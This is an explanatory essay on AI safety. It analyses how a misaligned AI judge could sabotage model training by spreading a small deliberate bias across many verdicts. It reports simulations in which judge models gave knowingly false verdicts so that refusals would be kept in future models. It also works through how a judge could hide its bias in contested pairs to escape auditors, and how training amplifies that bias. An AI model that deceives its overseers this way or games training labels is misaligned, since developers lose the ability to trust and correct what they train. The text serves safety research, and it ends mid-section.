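# Diffuse sabotage by a misaligned AI judge: many small biased verdicts

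## What does it mean for an AI judge to sabotage by many small biased verdicts?

An AI judge is a language model that grades the work of another language model. A developer gives the judge a question, one or more answers, and instructions about what counts as good. The judge returns a verdict, which is either a score for one answer or a choice of the better of two. Developers use such judges because they approximate human judgment and are faster and far cheaper than human graders, as *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026) notes. A judge with aims of its own could exploit this position by slightly favoring the answers that serve those aims, over many thousands of verdicts, without ever giving an outrageous one.

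*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a few standard formats for judging prompts, with examples. In pointwise scoring, the judge rates a single answer, say from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. In pairwise comparison, it sees two answers and names the better one. In reference-guided scoring, it compares the answer with a reference answer, which helps with factual questions where the judge's knowledge may fail. Developers often add a rubric, a list of criteria fixed in advance.

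The grading format affects the result. In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), practising attorneys graded answers that the researchers had built at three levels of quality for 30 legal tasks. Pairwise choices recovered the intended order far better than rubric scores did (a mean rank correlation of 0.908 against 0.150), and AI graders showed the same pattern. This is a good reason to ask which of two answers is better when nobody can write down the right answer in advance.

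### Where the verdicts go

The most direct use of a verdict is as a training label that tells a developer which of an assistant's answers to reinforce. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which the judge can supply the reward directly. Alternatively, the judge labels pairs of answers, and the developer fits a reward model to those labels. The reward model gives any answer a score, and the assistant is then trained to produce answers that score higher.

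Judges also help decide what data a new model trains on. According to *propella-1* (2026), the dominant method of data filtering since 2024 has been to have a large model score a sample of documents for educational value, train a small classifier to imitate those scores, and use the classifier to filter the rest. In *Edu-QuRating* (2026), a model distilled from pairwise judgments scored 322.25 million documents, and the filter kept the 16.12% that scored above the median on factual accuracy, lesson engagement and pedagogical structure. Any bias in the original verdicts can pass through the small model to documents the large model never scored.

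A third use is choosing between checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save at intervals during training. In one experiment, *Autorubric* (2026) used rubric scores from a Gemini model as the reward for 50 training steps, at a total judging cost of about $12, and also used rubric scores to select the best of ten checkpoints. The judge's scores therefore affected both how the model was trained and which version was reported.

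Finally, verdicts feed public rankings. Pasch (2025) says AI judges are widely used for benchmarking as well as fine-tuning, and asks whether they rate refusals of ethically sensitive requests differently from human users. If they do, a model could rise or fall in a ranking for a reason its users do not share. The example below concerns training because a biased training label changes the model itself, while a biased ranking misleads the people who read it.

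### Diffuse sabotage and concentrated failure

An AI is misaligned if it pursues aims that its developers did not intend, and it is scheming if it pursues such an aim covertly and strategically while appearing to comply. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar definition of scheming, though some researchers reserve the word for an AI that behaves well in training in order to gain power later. Sabotage is narrower than misalignment in the broad sense. Anthropic (2025), in a report on the sabotage risk from its model Claude Opus 4, sets aside faults such as sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. Overrating flattering answers is a defect in a judge, but it is sabotage only if the judge does it in order to bring something about.

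Diffuse sabotage is deliberate harm that an AI spreads over many actions, none of them damaging or incriminating alone. In Anthropic's example, a model does safety research slightly worse than it could, writing somewhat buggier code, proposing somewhat less promising ideas and occasionally reaching a wrong conclusion, all within the range of ordinary incompetence. A concentrated failure is harm from one or a few actions, each serious in itself. In that case, the same model would do most of its work properly but tamper with a handful of important experiments to reverse their results. Anthropic judged the overall risk from Opus 4 to be very low. It also rated monitoring as a weaker protection against diffuse sabotage than against the concentrated kind, and for the diffuse kind it relied more heavily on the absence of any sign that the model had stable aims to act on.

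Hebbar (2025), in *Low-stakes Control*, a talk on the sabotage of safety research, classifies such threats by how many actions a catastrophe takes and how incriminating each action looks to an auditor. If it takes thousands of actions and each is plainly malicious, random spot checks solve the problem. If it takes five and each looks like an innocent bug, Hebbar considers the situation probably hopeless. The difficult but tractable cases lie between these extremes. They include a judge that slightly biases its verdicts on a great many pairs, where the actions are numerous but each looks harmless. Training labels are also a standard example of a low-stakes setting, where any small number of decisions matters little and only average behaviour counts.

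These distinctions come from AI control, the study of how to use AI systems safely even if they are misaligned and try to get around the safeguards. Redwood Research's *Prioritizing threats for AI control* adds that failures form a spectrum from concentrated to spread out. A judge's sabotage could fall anywhere on this spectrum, from one absurd verdict on a crucial comparison to a slight bias across a whole dataset.

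### Why style, tone and helpfulness

If a judge marks a correct proof as wrong, anyone with the answer key can find the error, and many such errors in one direction would look suspicious. Bowkis and colleagues call tasks of this kind crisp, meaning that success is verifiable and experts reliably agree. On a fuzzy task, the criteria are unclear and reasonable experts may disagree. Most of what people want from an assistant's manner is fuzzy, since there is no answer key for whether a response should have been warmer, shorter, or more cautious.

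AI judges often disagree about which answer is better. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 50,013 pairs of answers to 21 AI judges. On average, two judges agreed on the better answer 74.0% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. On one question about home workouts, 19 judges split 8 to 11. All 19 found the same answer more specific, and nearly all found the other more insightful, but they differed over which quality should count for more. An auditor who checked one of these verdicts would find a reasonable justification for it, whichever answer the judge chose.

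People are no more unanimous. Seven human raters in the same study agreed on 62.1% of overall choices across 23 cases, but the researchers picked nearly all of those cases because models disagreed about them, so the figure is lower than it would be on ordinary pairs. In *The Human Creativity Benchmark*, Hopkins, Nulty and colleagues (2026) collected about 15,000 judgments from creative professionals, who agreed on checkable matters such as illegible text. Once the work was technically competent, their rankings increasingly followed personal taste. The study covers images, video and web design, so it supports the point about prose only by analogy, but the analogy seems fair.

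Biased verdicts are easier to hide in matters of taste, such as tone, because disagreements about taste are hard to settle. AI judges also disagree about facts. When two judges in *JudgeProfile* chose different winners, they agreed on which answer was more factually accurate only 64.2% of the time, compared with 91.5% for harmfulness. But a developer can settle a factual disagreement by looking up the answer. For tone, the best substitute is a reference label, which is a verdict from a source the developer trusts more than the judge. That source is usually a careful human, and another careful human might have given a different verdict.

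Cao and colleagues also report that when two judges had clear views on at least 20 shared qualities of the answers and agreed on every one, the judges still picked different winners 14.5% of the time. A dishonest judge could therefore write an explanation that describes both answers accurately, in terms any honest judge would endorse, and bias the verdict only through how much weight it gives each quality.

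### Three causes of a wrong verdict

Without an answer key, it is not obvious what would make a single verdict on a close pair wrong, so we measure bias over many verdicts. A trait is a feature of an answer, other than its quality, that a judge may favour, such as its length, its position in the prompt, or its attitude to some subject. Verdict bias, written ε, is the difference between how often the judge chooses the answer with the trait and how often an honest judge would. A judge can be biased in this sense even if each of its verdicts is defensible.

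A judge's least worrying errors are random. It misreads an answer, or finds two answers so close that it would choose differently on a second run. These errors favor any given trait about as often as they count against it. They make the labels noisier and training on them less efficient, but over many pairs they don't push the trained model in any particular direction.

Unintended systematic bias pushes verdicts in a consistent direction, but without any purpose behind it. Magistrali and colleagues list several kinds that researchers have reported, including preferences for answers in a certain position, for longer answers, and for answers that resemble the judge's own. Data filters have the same problem. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026) shows that rewriting a text in the style of Wikipedia can raise its score for educational value enough to pass the filter. Presumably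 nobody intended the classifier to reward that style. It learned to do so from labels that another language model had produced.

A judge is deliberately biased when it recognises the honest verdict but gives a different one because of its consequences. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports this behaviour in simulation. The researchers showed judges transcripts in which a model had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, asked whether the model had complied, and told the judges that a truthful "no" would help train such refusals out of future models. Several Claude models often answered that it had complied, and some first acknowledged in their written reasoning that this was literally false. The researchers had chosen transcripts that touched on values Claude models hold, and the rubric had a single right answer. The experiment is evidence that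 a judge can act on such a motive, but it is far from an observed case of diffuse sabotage.

A reward model fitted to the labels will learn any consistent bias in them, whether or not anyone intended it. But the cause matters for finding the bias and predicting how it will behave. A judge that favors long answers out of habit should keep favoring them however the developer uses its labels. In the simulations, by contrast, false labels became much rarer when Lynch and colleagues reversed the stated consequence and kept the transcripts the same. A deliberate bias may also disappear whenever the judge suspects it is being checked, which we wouldn't expect of a habit.

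### A million comparisons

Suppose a developer trains an assistant using an AI judge that compares 1,000,000 pairs of answers. In each pair, one answer encourages reliance on AI more than the other. For example, a user asks how to deal with a difficult landlord. Both answers give the same sound advice, but one ends by suggesting a local tenants' group, and the other by inviting the user to paste in the landlord's reply for help with the next step. An honest judge would choose the reliance-encouraging answer in 50% of pairs. The misaligned judge chooses it in 52%, a bias of two percentage points (ε = 0.02). These figures are invented for illustration, and nobody has measured this bias in a real judge.

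The judge has given 520,000 verdicts for reliance, where an honest judge would have given about 500,000. Producing that gap takes changing one verdict in fifty. The gap is too large to be luck, since tossing a fair coin for every pair would give a total with a standard deviation of 500, and the excess is forty times that. But the developer can't tell from the total whether the bias is deliberate. The comparison also depends on knowing that the honest rate is 50%. With a real dataset the developer wouldn't know the honest rate, and if the reliance-encouraging answers were slightly more helpful overall, an honest judge could also favor them 52% of the time.

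The judge could also limit its bias to pairs without an obvious winner. In the *JudgeProfile* collection, 23.0% of pairs were contested, meaning that at least a third of the judges with a definite view sided with the minority. At the same rate, about 230,000 of the million pairs here would be contested. If honest verdicts on those pairs also split evenly, about 115,000 would go against the reliance-encouraging answer. The judge could reach its 52% by reversing 20,000 of these, roughly one in six, and judging every other pair honestly.

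## Do low stakes per verdict make a judge's errors tolerable?

In the example of a million comparisons, the judge reaches its 52% by reversing 20,000 verdicts in cases where honest judges disagree anyway. Deleting any one of those verdicts would hardly change the trained assistant. In 2021, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, wrote about conditions under which an AI system's individual mistakes stop mattering. That work supports the best argument that a judge making such small decisions can often be wrong, or even dishonest, without doing much harm.

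### Christiano's low-stakes setting

In Christiano's low-stakes setting, only a system's average behaviour over long periods matters, where "long" means much longer than the developer needs to collect new data and retrain. The setting excludes systems that could quickly corrupt their own training or seize resources, because later training would not undo that.

Training labels seem to be low-stakes because the developer keeps the data and, if the assistant starts to behave oddly, can relabel the pairs and train again. By contrast, one bad decision by a system that controls a power station could do permanent damage.

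In the formal version, T is the number of decisions, and ρ (rho) is the largest loss that any one decision can cause, assuming the system behaves well afterward. Retraining lags by k decisions, so the developer can train on everything up to decision t before the system makes decision t + k. The goal is to keep the total loss, compared with an aligned model, within O(ρk√T), meaning at most a constant times ρk√T.

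Suppose that ρ, k and the constant all equal 1. After 10,000 decisions the total loss is at most 100, or 0.01 per decision. After 1,000,000 it is at most 1,000, or 0.001 per decision. The limit on the total keeps growing, but the limit per decision shrinks as 1/√T, so a system that runs long enough does almost as well as an aligned one. A long delay weakens this guarantee. With k = 100, the limit after a million decisions is 0.1 per decision, a hundred times higher.

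### From small mistakes to a small total

The argument first splits the total loss into the losses from single decisions. Let U<sub>t</sub>(y) be the expected utility if the system gives output y at step t and acts as an aligned model from then on. If y\*<sub>t</sub> is the aligned output and y<sub>t</sub> the actual one, the loss from that decision is U<sub>t</sub>(y\*<sub>t</sub>) − U<sub>t</sub>(y<sub>t</sub>). U<sub>t+1</sub>(y\*<sub>t+1</sub>) equals U<sub>t</sub>(y<sub>t</sub>), because both describe the same history up to step t followed by aligned behaviour. When we add up the losses, the middle terms cancel, leaving the gap in expected utility between a wholly aligned history and the actual one. A system that never learned could lose ρ at every step, for a total of ρT.

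Learning can limit a model's total shortfall against the best fixed model to an amount proportional to √T, where T is the number of decisions. Suppose the developer adjusts the model slightly after each decision, in the direction that would have lowered its loss. If the loss is convex, meaning roughly that it is shaped like a single bowl, a standard result limits the total shortfall to D²/(2η) + ηG²T/2, where D is the distance from the model's starting settings to the best ones, G is the steepest slope of the loss, and η is the step size. Small steps make the first term large because the model takes a long time to reach the bottom of the bowl, while large steps make the second term large because each example moves the model too far. The step size that minimizes the sum is η = D/(G√T), which gives a limit of DG√T.

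Christiano thinks this still holds when circumstances change. If users start asking a new kind of question, the model may answer badly for a while, but retraining on the new questions corrects it, and in a low-stakes setting the losses in the meantime are small.

The argument has a gap because a neural network's loss is not convex. It has many separate minima, and nobody can prove much about how training moves among them. Christiano replies that if training can't find the best settings, this hurts aligned and misaligned models alike, so the fair comparison is with the best model that training can find. This reply is heuristic, though he considered it consistent with the experiments he knew of.

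The developer must also retrain in time and have a correct objective to train on, meaning a training signal that equals each output's real utility plus unbiased noise. Christiano concedes that nobody can compute real utilities, because the best decision may depend on facts that come to light only years later, so he settles for doing as well as an aligned model in expectation. He uses the low-stakes setting to set aside most other difficulties and focus on finding a good objective.

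### When the judge supplies the objective

An assistant trained on a judge's verdicts has those verdicts as its objective, so Christiano's argument implies that training will bring it close to whatever the judge rewards. If the judge has a two-point bias toward answers that encourage reliance on AI, better training reproduces the bias more faithfully. Retraining on new labels from the same judge doesn't help, because a second million verdicts would contain another 20,000 reversals in the same direction. In the formula, k is the delay before the system trains on correct feedback. If correct feedback about the trait never arrives, k has no upper limit and the formula gives no finite bound.

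A defender of the judge can reasonably reply that the judge is also a model, so the developer can train it on reference labels from careful humans. The argument then applies one level up, with the humans supplying the objective and the judge learning it. Bowkis and colleagues give this some support by describing writing as a fuzzy task that is still easy to supervise, because people can give a reliable training signal. I think the reply succeeds if the reference labels are numerous enough and unbiased on the trait in question. But recognising a well-written answer is much easier than noticing that one verdict in fifty is wrong.

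Human labels can also be biased. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) examines biases that come from the raters' condition. Such a bias can push preferences in one direction on certain kinds of prompt, and raters who work under similar conditions can share it. A judge trained on their labels could learn the bias without any aim of its own.

Christiano also warned that low stakes do not make a situation safe. He imagined a world with so many safeguards that any big change had to happen in tiny steps over thousands of days. AI could still cause great trouble there if people couldn't understand what it was doing, because things would get worse one small step at a time. A biased judge of style differs in that people can understand each case it judges. Anyone can read the two answers about the landlord and understand both, but people can't easily see the pattern across a million such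 verdicts.

*Unexploitable search*, a proposal from the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team, describes a problem that remains even when the objective is correct: if many outputs would earn the same high reward, a misaligned AI can choose among them to serve an aim that spans many queries. Its example is an AI that gives sound advice on which experiments to run but systematically fails to mention things the researchers have overlooked. A judge has the same freedom whenever two answers are equally good. A perfect measure of utility would penalize each biased choice for its tiny share of the eventual harm, but in practice a developer scores the quality of the answers, which is the same for both.

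### Random flips and a constant bias

The case for tolerating errors is strongest when they are random. Suppose careful people would prefer answers with some trait 60% of the time, and the judge flips 10% of its verdicts at random. The judge then favors the trait in 0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 40% = 58% of its verdicts. The preference looks weaker but is still for the trait. In general, random flips at rate f multiply the distance from 50% by 1 − 2f, so an even split stays even however noisy the judge is.

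A two-point bias turns an even split into 52:48, creating a preference where people have none. If the true preference were 60:40, a judge that flipped 40% of its verdicts at random would also report 52:48. A reward model can't distinguish, from those totals alone, a real preference obscured by many random errors from a false one created by a slight bias.

Collecting more verdicts averages out a judge's random errors but leaves its bias in place. With 2,500 verdicts, chance moves the share favoring one side by about one percentage point, so a two-point bias is fairly hard to detect. With a million, chance moves it by only about 0.05 points. This helps an auditor who knows the honest rate, but it is bad for a reward model that simply fits the labels. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* illustrates this with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula that converts a difference between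 two rewards into a probability of preferring one answer. If bias moves that probability from 0.50 to 0.53, an exactly fitted reward model gives the favored answer a reward about 0.12 higher on the formula's scale.

Experiments on preference labels mostly support the claim that training tolerates random errors, although the errors still reduce performance. In *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026), researchers flipped some labels and measured how often the trained models beat the model they started from. On one dataset, models trained with DPO, a common method, won 85.4% of the time with no labels flipped, 80.4% with 20% flipped and 69.8% with 40% flipped. A variant designed to resist noise stayed at 88.2% with 20% flipped and fell to 81.6% with 40%. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), reward models trained on helpfulness ratings remained competitive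 when a quarter of the labels were random.

*Beyond Binary Preferences* also found that a systematic shift in the ratings did very little damage. This exception presumably arises because a rater who is too generous to every answer leaves their order unchanged. A systematic error does harm when it favors one answer over another, which happens only if the error depends on a feature of the answer.

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) gives a fuller theory for training on questions with a known answer, where a checker marks each response right or wrong. It describes the checker by a number J, the rate at which the checker accepts good answers minus the rate at which it accepts bad ones. The theory predicts that if J is positive, training eventually removes bad answers, and noise only slows this down. If J is zero, the model being trained learns nothing, and if J is negative, it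 gets worse. A checker that errs at random 10% of the time in each direction has J = 0.8, the same factor by which random flips shrink a preference. When Rad and colleagues added artificial noise while training a small model to write code, accuracy improved when J was positive and declined when it was negative.

This tolerance has limits in practice. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of faulty checkers. In one, a Qwen model trained with flipped rewards on 40% of the questions still rose from 4.82% to 72.02% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.85% with clean rewards. But a Llama model collapsed with 30% flipped. In another study, flipping 10% of individual rewards lowered scores by 3.0 to 4.7 points. A limited training budget or a KL penalty, a training term that keeps a model close to its earlier version, can turn slower learning into a worse final model.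 Of the 46 studies that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on any particular threshold.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared random and systematic errors in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained models on sums of decimal numbers, using a checker whose faults they controlled. Moderate random errors mostly delayed learning. Systematically rejecting correct answers in a certain format also mostly delayed it, because the model learned to use another format. Systematically accepting wrong answers was worse. When the checker accepted any response containing the word "Certainly", the model stopped improving at a mediocre level. When the word was "python", the model learned to write imitation code with an invented result. Gupta and Joshi give its final accuracy as 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a clean checker.

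In the experiment that most resembles a biased judge, Egashira and colleagues had the checker accept answers within a certain distance of the correct one, on either side, and training stalled. They then limited the range to one side, either above or below the correct answer. The checker made fewer errors, but the trained models were worse, probably because the remaining errors all pushed the models in the same direction.

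Egashira and colleagues also tested a partial remedy, which was to use a perfect checker at every tenth step. This rescued training that would otherwise have stalled, but in most cases the models kept the behaviour that the faulty checker rewarded and learned to combine it with correct answers. A perfect checker of sums tests only whether the answer is right, so it gives a model no reason to stop writing "Certainly". By the same logic, human checks on whether advice is sound would not remove a habit of encouraging reliance unless the checkers were looking for it.

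These are much cruder faults than a two-point bias. The checker accepted every response that contained the word, and Gupta and Joshi note that the model did not learn to exploit a word that worked only half the time. In arithmetic, correct answers also earn a reward, so a weak false signal competes with a strong true one. If a trait is unrelated to quality, the honest part of the judge's verdicts doesn't discourage it, so a weaker signal may be enough for the model to learn it. How much a small bias changes a trained model needs a separate calculation, and it depends heavily on how hard the developer optimises.

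A real judge's errors are also probably not random. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes the noise in real training data as often systematic and ambiguous. Gupta and Joshi argue that when a reward can't be checked against an independent source, as with judges and rubrics, the errors that such a check would have exposed become systematic by construction. Judgments of tone usually can't be checked this way.

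### A safety case that relies on low stakes

The low-stakes premise already appears in proposals for showing that an AI system is safe. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines how a developer might argue that an AI research agent will not sabotage its work. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. In this one, the developer trains the agent through debate, in which two AI systems argue about an answer, a model that simulates human judgment picks the winner, and training rewards the winner. The researchers, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, say that current techniques are not good enough to make the argument strong.

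The case makes four main claims: that the agent has learned to debate well, that debating well means being honest in nearly all cases, that continued training keeps the error rate low once the agent is in use, and that the few remaining errors can't add up to an unacceptable outcome. The fourth is the low-stakes premise, which Buhl and colleagues defend by assuming that every error is as harmful as it could be and then counting errors. If effective sabotage takes Z bad actions, the agent must be unlikely to commit that many before the developer resets it. In an invented example, an agent that takes 1,000 actions per run and errs in 0.1% of them commits one bad action on average, so a plot that needs fifty is very unlikely to succeed.

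A judge does badly by the same count. If 2% of a million verdicts are reversed, that makes 20,000 bad actions, all of which go into the same reward model. Resetting the judge between verdicts doesn't remove the bias, because the bias doesn't depend on memory. Buhl and colleagues recognise a version of this problem. Their argument fails if separate runs can coordinate, and they mention that runs of the same underlying system might do so without communicating.

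They also give a version of Christiano's bound that allows for mistakes that training never removes: O(ρk√T + ρε′T), where ε′ is the fraction of cases in which the trained system errs. (This ε′ is an error rate, and differs from the verdict bias ε.) With ρ, k and the constants set to 1 again, and an error rate of 0.02, the first term after a million decisions is 1,000 and the second is 20,000. The second term overtakes the first after only 2,500 decisions, and the loss per decision then approaches 0.02. This bound assigns every mistake the maximum loss, although a reversal on a close pair does very little harm. A smaller ρ shrinks both terms equally, however, so the second still dominates. Whether the total matters then depends on how large the accumulated harm is, which can't be determined from the low stakes of each verdict alone.

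Buhl and colleagues write that random errors in the judging "should wash out over the course of training", and worry only about systematic ones. Their main worry about the model that simulates human judgment is that it will scheme to misrepresent that judgment, possibly in collusion with the system in training. They suggest testing whether the judge is capable of such deception, but admit that the tests may not be reassuring once judges are sufficiently capable. The judges that Lynch and colleagues studied in simulation already gave false verdicts because of what the verdicts would lead to, so I doubt that models of that strength are incapable of such deception. The safety case by Buhl and colleagues also excludes questions that involve value judgments, and is restricted to AI research partly to avoid human bias, so it offers no direct assurance about a judge of warmth or helpfulness.

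In a forum discussion of the paper, a sceptic predicted that the AI systems would subvert the arrangement, perhaps by persuading a human to let them out. Buhl, posting as Marie_DB, agreed that the low-stakes claim was the weakest part of the sketch, because the agent might undermine the safeguards by persuading people or interfering with its own continued training. Buhl called the claim a stopgap, since the team wanted to extend the work to high-stakes settings, but was still more hopeful than the sceptic that other controls could protect the arrangement for a useful period. Buhl also wrote that the sketch says little about collusion between the debaters and the judge.

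This concession is about the sceptic's fear that an AI would break out of the low-stakes setting. A biased judge poses a different danger, because a judge with a two-point bias can move the average while staying in that setting and leaving every safeguard alone.

### Errors with a common cause

A judge's errors average out over many verdicts only if they are largely independent. If any two errors have a correlation of 0.01, the average of n errors is as uncertain as the average of n/(1 + 0.01(n − 1)) independent ones. For a million verdicts, that is about 100 independent errors, so a very slight influence shared by all the verdicts removes nearly all the protection from averaging.

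Bowkis and colleagues argue that AI errors will share causes in this way. Copies of one model have the same weights, and even different models often have similar training data and methods. Agents trained against the same reward model inherit its systematic biases. Their argument is about research, where ten papers by AI agents might each suggest that the next model is safe and together look like overwhelming evidence. If all ten rest on the same mistaken assumption, they are little better evidence than one. The reasoning applies fairly directly to verdicts, since a million labels from one judge all come from the same model. Adding judges may help only a little, as Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading models carried about as much information as two independent votes.

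Bowkis and colleagues also expect errors to be concentrated where human reviewers are least likely to catch them. When people reward work that looks right, training removes the mistakes they notice and leaves the ones they miss. AI systems may also make mistakes unlike human ones, which reviewers don't think to look for, and produce so much work that reviewers hurry. The argument by Bowkis and colleagues suggests that training a judge to agree with human graders should remove its obvious biases, such as a crude preference for length, before the subtle ones, but they did not measure this in judges.

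Bowkis and colleagues set deliberate sabotage aside to show that automated research could go wrong without it. Their argument therefore gives no evidence that any judge is scheming, but it does show that a developer can't conclude that errors will cancel just because a judge isn't scheming. A scheming judge could produce the same pattern on purpose by biasing only its verdicts on contested pairs.

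Errors with a common cause are in one way easier for the developer to handle than independent mistakes, which have to be found one at a time. A bias that affects every batch of verdicts can show up in any sufficiently large sample, and correcting the judge can remove it from all later verdicts.

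## How much does a small bias in verdicts change a model trained on them?

Training can amplify a small bias in verdicts because it pushes the assistant toward the answers that score highest, rather than copying the proportions in the labels. A slight advantage in score can then decide between answers that are otherwise equal. The judge in the landlord example favors reliance on AI in 52% of its verdicts. Under textbook assumptions, an assistant trained on those verdicts encourages reliance in 69% of its answers if the developer optimises moderately, and in 98% if the developer optimises hard.

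Those two figures are calculations. None of the experiments described below trained a model on verdicts with a two-point bias, so each tests only part of the reasoning.

### From verdicts to a reward

The calculation runs the Bradley–Terry formula backward, from preferences to rewards. If p is the probability that the judge prefers answer A to answer B, the difference between their rewards is ln(p/(1 − p)), which is the log-odds of A winning. For two equally good answers, only one of which has the trait, p is 0.5 + ε, so the trait earns a reward gap of

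gap = ln((0.5 + ε)/(0.5 − ε)) ≈ 4ε.

For ε = 0.02 the gap is only ln(0.52/0.48), or 0.08. If the judge prefers an answer four times in five, the gap is ln 4, or about 1.39, which is 17 times as large. But the reward model adds the 0.08 to every answer that has the trait, so when two answers are otherwise equal, the one with the trait always scores higher, even though the judge chose it only 52% of the time.

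A real judge's bias would vary from pair to pair. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses this general case for RLHF, the training of models on rewards fitted to human preferences. It considers pairs in which exactly one answer has the trait. If the Bradley–Terry model fits the preferences, the average reward gap between the answer with the trait and the one without it equals the average log-odds that the answer with the trait is preferred.

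A judge can therefore hide its bias in contested pairs without reducing its average effect. In the earlier example, the reversals gave the reliance-encouraging answer 135,000 of the 230,000 contested pairs, or 58.7%, which corresponds to log-odds of 0.35. If the honest verdicts favor neither side on average, the overall gap is 0.23 × 0.35, or 0.08 again. A reward model that learned exactly where the bias applied would concentrate the whole effect on questions where the answers were close, and the assistant would change far more on those questions than the average suggests.

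Honest verdicts can also cancel a bias. Shapira and colleagues note that a trait can win most of its comparisons and still get a lower average reward if it occasionally loses by a lot. Suppose that in one pair out of twenty, encouraging reliance makes an answer plainly worse, perhaps because the user needs a lawyer, and these answers win only 18% of the time. Their log-odds of −1.52 cancel a gap of 0.08 on each of the other nineteen pairs. This works only if the reward model learns a single value for the trait. A better reward model would penalize the trait when the user needs a lawyer and still reward it elsewhere.

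### From a reward to a trained model

The developer now trains the assistant to raise its reward, with a KL penalty. Suppose the reference model, usually the assistant as it was before this training, shows the trait in a share q of its answers and the trained model in a share p. If the answers differ in nothing else, training maximizes

p × gap − β[p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))].

The first term is the reward that the trait brings in. The bracket is the KL divergence, which measures how far the trained model has moved from the reference model, and β sets its price. Setting the derivative with respect to p to zero gives

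p/(1 − p) = q/(1 − q) × e<sup>gap/β</sup>.

Training therefore multiplies the odds of the trait by e<sup>gap/β</sup>. Because β is usually small, a small gap can have a large effect. With β = 0.1, the odds grow by a factor of 2.23, raising a trait from 50% to 69%. With β = 0.02, the factor is about 55, and the trait rises from 50% to 98%.

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, prove an equivalent result for a choice between two outputs. Training raises the judges' preference odds to the power 1/β, which is the tenth power when β = 0.1. They give the usual range of β as 0.01 to 0.1, so the 69% is at the mild end. In their example, 80% of people prefer one output, and a model trained with β = 0.1 produces it 99.9999% of the time. With no penalty, as *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) notes, the optimal model gives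 only the answer with the highest reward, so even the slightest bias would settle every tie.

The table applies the formula to a trait that starts in 50% of answers.

| Verdict bias (ε) | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 | β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 55% | 60% | 73% |
| 0.01 | 60% | 69% | 88% |
| 0.02 | 69% | 83% | 98% |
| 0.05 | 88% | 98% | over 99.9% |

Several values recur because, for small biases, the result depends only on the ratio of ε to β. If a developer halves β, the same bias in the judge has twice the effect. Raising β would shrink the effect, but the assistant would also learn less from the honest verdicts.

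Developers also train in rounds, collecting new verdicts on the latest model's answers and using that model as the next reference. If the judge keeps its two-point bias, each round at β = 0.1 multiplies the odds of the trait by 2.23 again, taking it from 50% to 69%, then 83%, then 92%. Three such rounds have the same effect as one round with β at a third of its value. No single round changes the model dramatically, but the accumulated effect an auditor could find in the model is larger than the bias in the verdicts.

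This amplification is often useful. In the earlier example, random flips made a true preference of 60% appear in the labels as 58%. At β = 0.1, a model trained on those labels shows the trait 96% of the time, compared with 98% for one trained on clean labels, so the noise has little effect. Slocum and colleagues mention a widely used dataset in which raters disagreed 37% of the time, probably largely at random. When disagreement is random, overweighting the majority works like taking a vote. But raising the odds to a high power amplifies a false preference in the labels just as much as a true one.

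### How far the assumptions hold

The formula describes the optimum, and actual training may stop well short of it. Shapira and colleagues' analysis assumes unlimited comparison data and exact optimisation, neither of which a developer has. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) separates a trained model's departure from a target into a part that comes from the objective and a part that comes from limited data, limited capacity and imperfect optimisation. More data can remove the second part under suitable conditions, but the bias in this calculation would remain because it comes from the objective.

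The optimal model can be very far from the reference model. Suppose that differences between answers other than the trait give their rewards a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. At β = 0.1, the optimal model's average answer would then score ten standard deviations above the reference model's average. Training is unlikely to find such answers. A run that stops early behaves roughly as if β were larger, so the trait spreads less.

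Best-of-N selection is a milder form of optimisation. The developer leaves the model unchanged, draws N answers to each question, and keeps the one with the highest reward. With the same spread of rewards and N = 16, a gap of 0.08 raises the share of answers with the trait from 50% to only about 53.5%, because other differences between the answers usually determine which one has the highest reward. The same biased reward can therefore change that share by a few percentage points or by nearly fifty, depending on how hard the developer optimises.

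The bias also has no effect unless the reference model shows the trait in some answers but not others. If an assistant never encourages reliance, for example, the judge has no such answers to reward. For weak optimisation, the trait's share changes by about q(1 − q) × gap/β, which is largest when the reference model shows the trait half the time. A trait that starts in 1% of answers reaches 2.2% at β = 0.1, but 36% at β = 0.02.

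Finally, the calculation assumes that the trait is unrelated to quality. If honest judges chose the answer with the trait only 45% of the time, training on their verdicts at β = 0.1 would reduce the trait from 50% to 12%. A judge with a two-point bias would choose it 47% of the time, and training would reduce it to 23%. The developer would see an unwanted habit declining as intended, and might not notice that it was still nearly twice as common as it would be after honest training. When the honest preference is closer to even, the bias can reverse the direction of training. If honest judges chose the trait 49% of the time, training would reduce it to 40%, but the same two-point bias would bring the rate to 51% and training would raise the trait to 60%.

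Measuring these pressures during actual training would give better estimates. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces trait selection decomposition, a formal framework for quantifying the training pressures that make a trait more common. Apollo tested it across several reinforcement-learning setups. In principle, researchers could use it to measure how fast a biased reward spreads a given trait, instead of relying on the textbook optimum.

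### The same bias in a ranking

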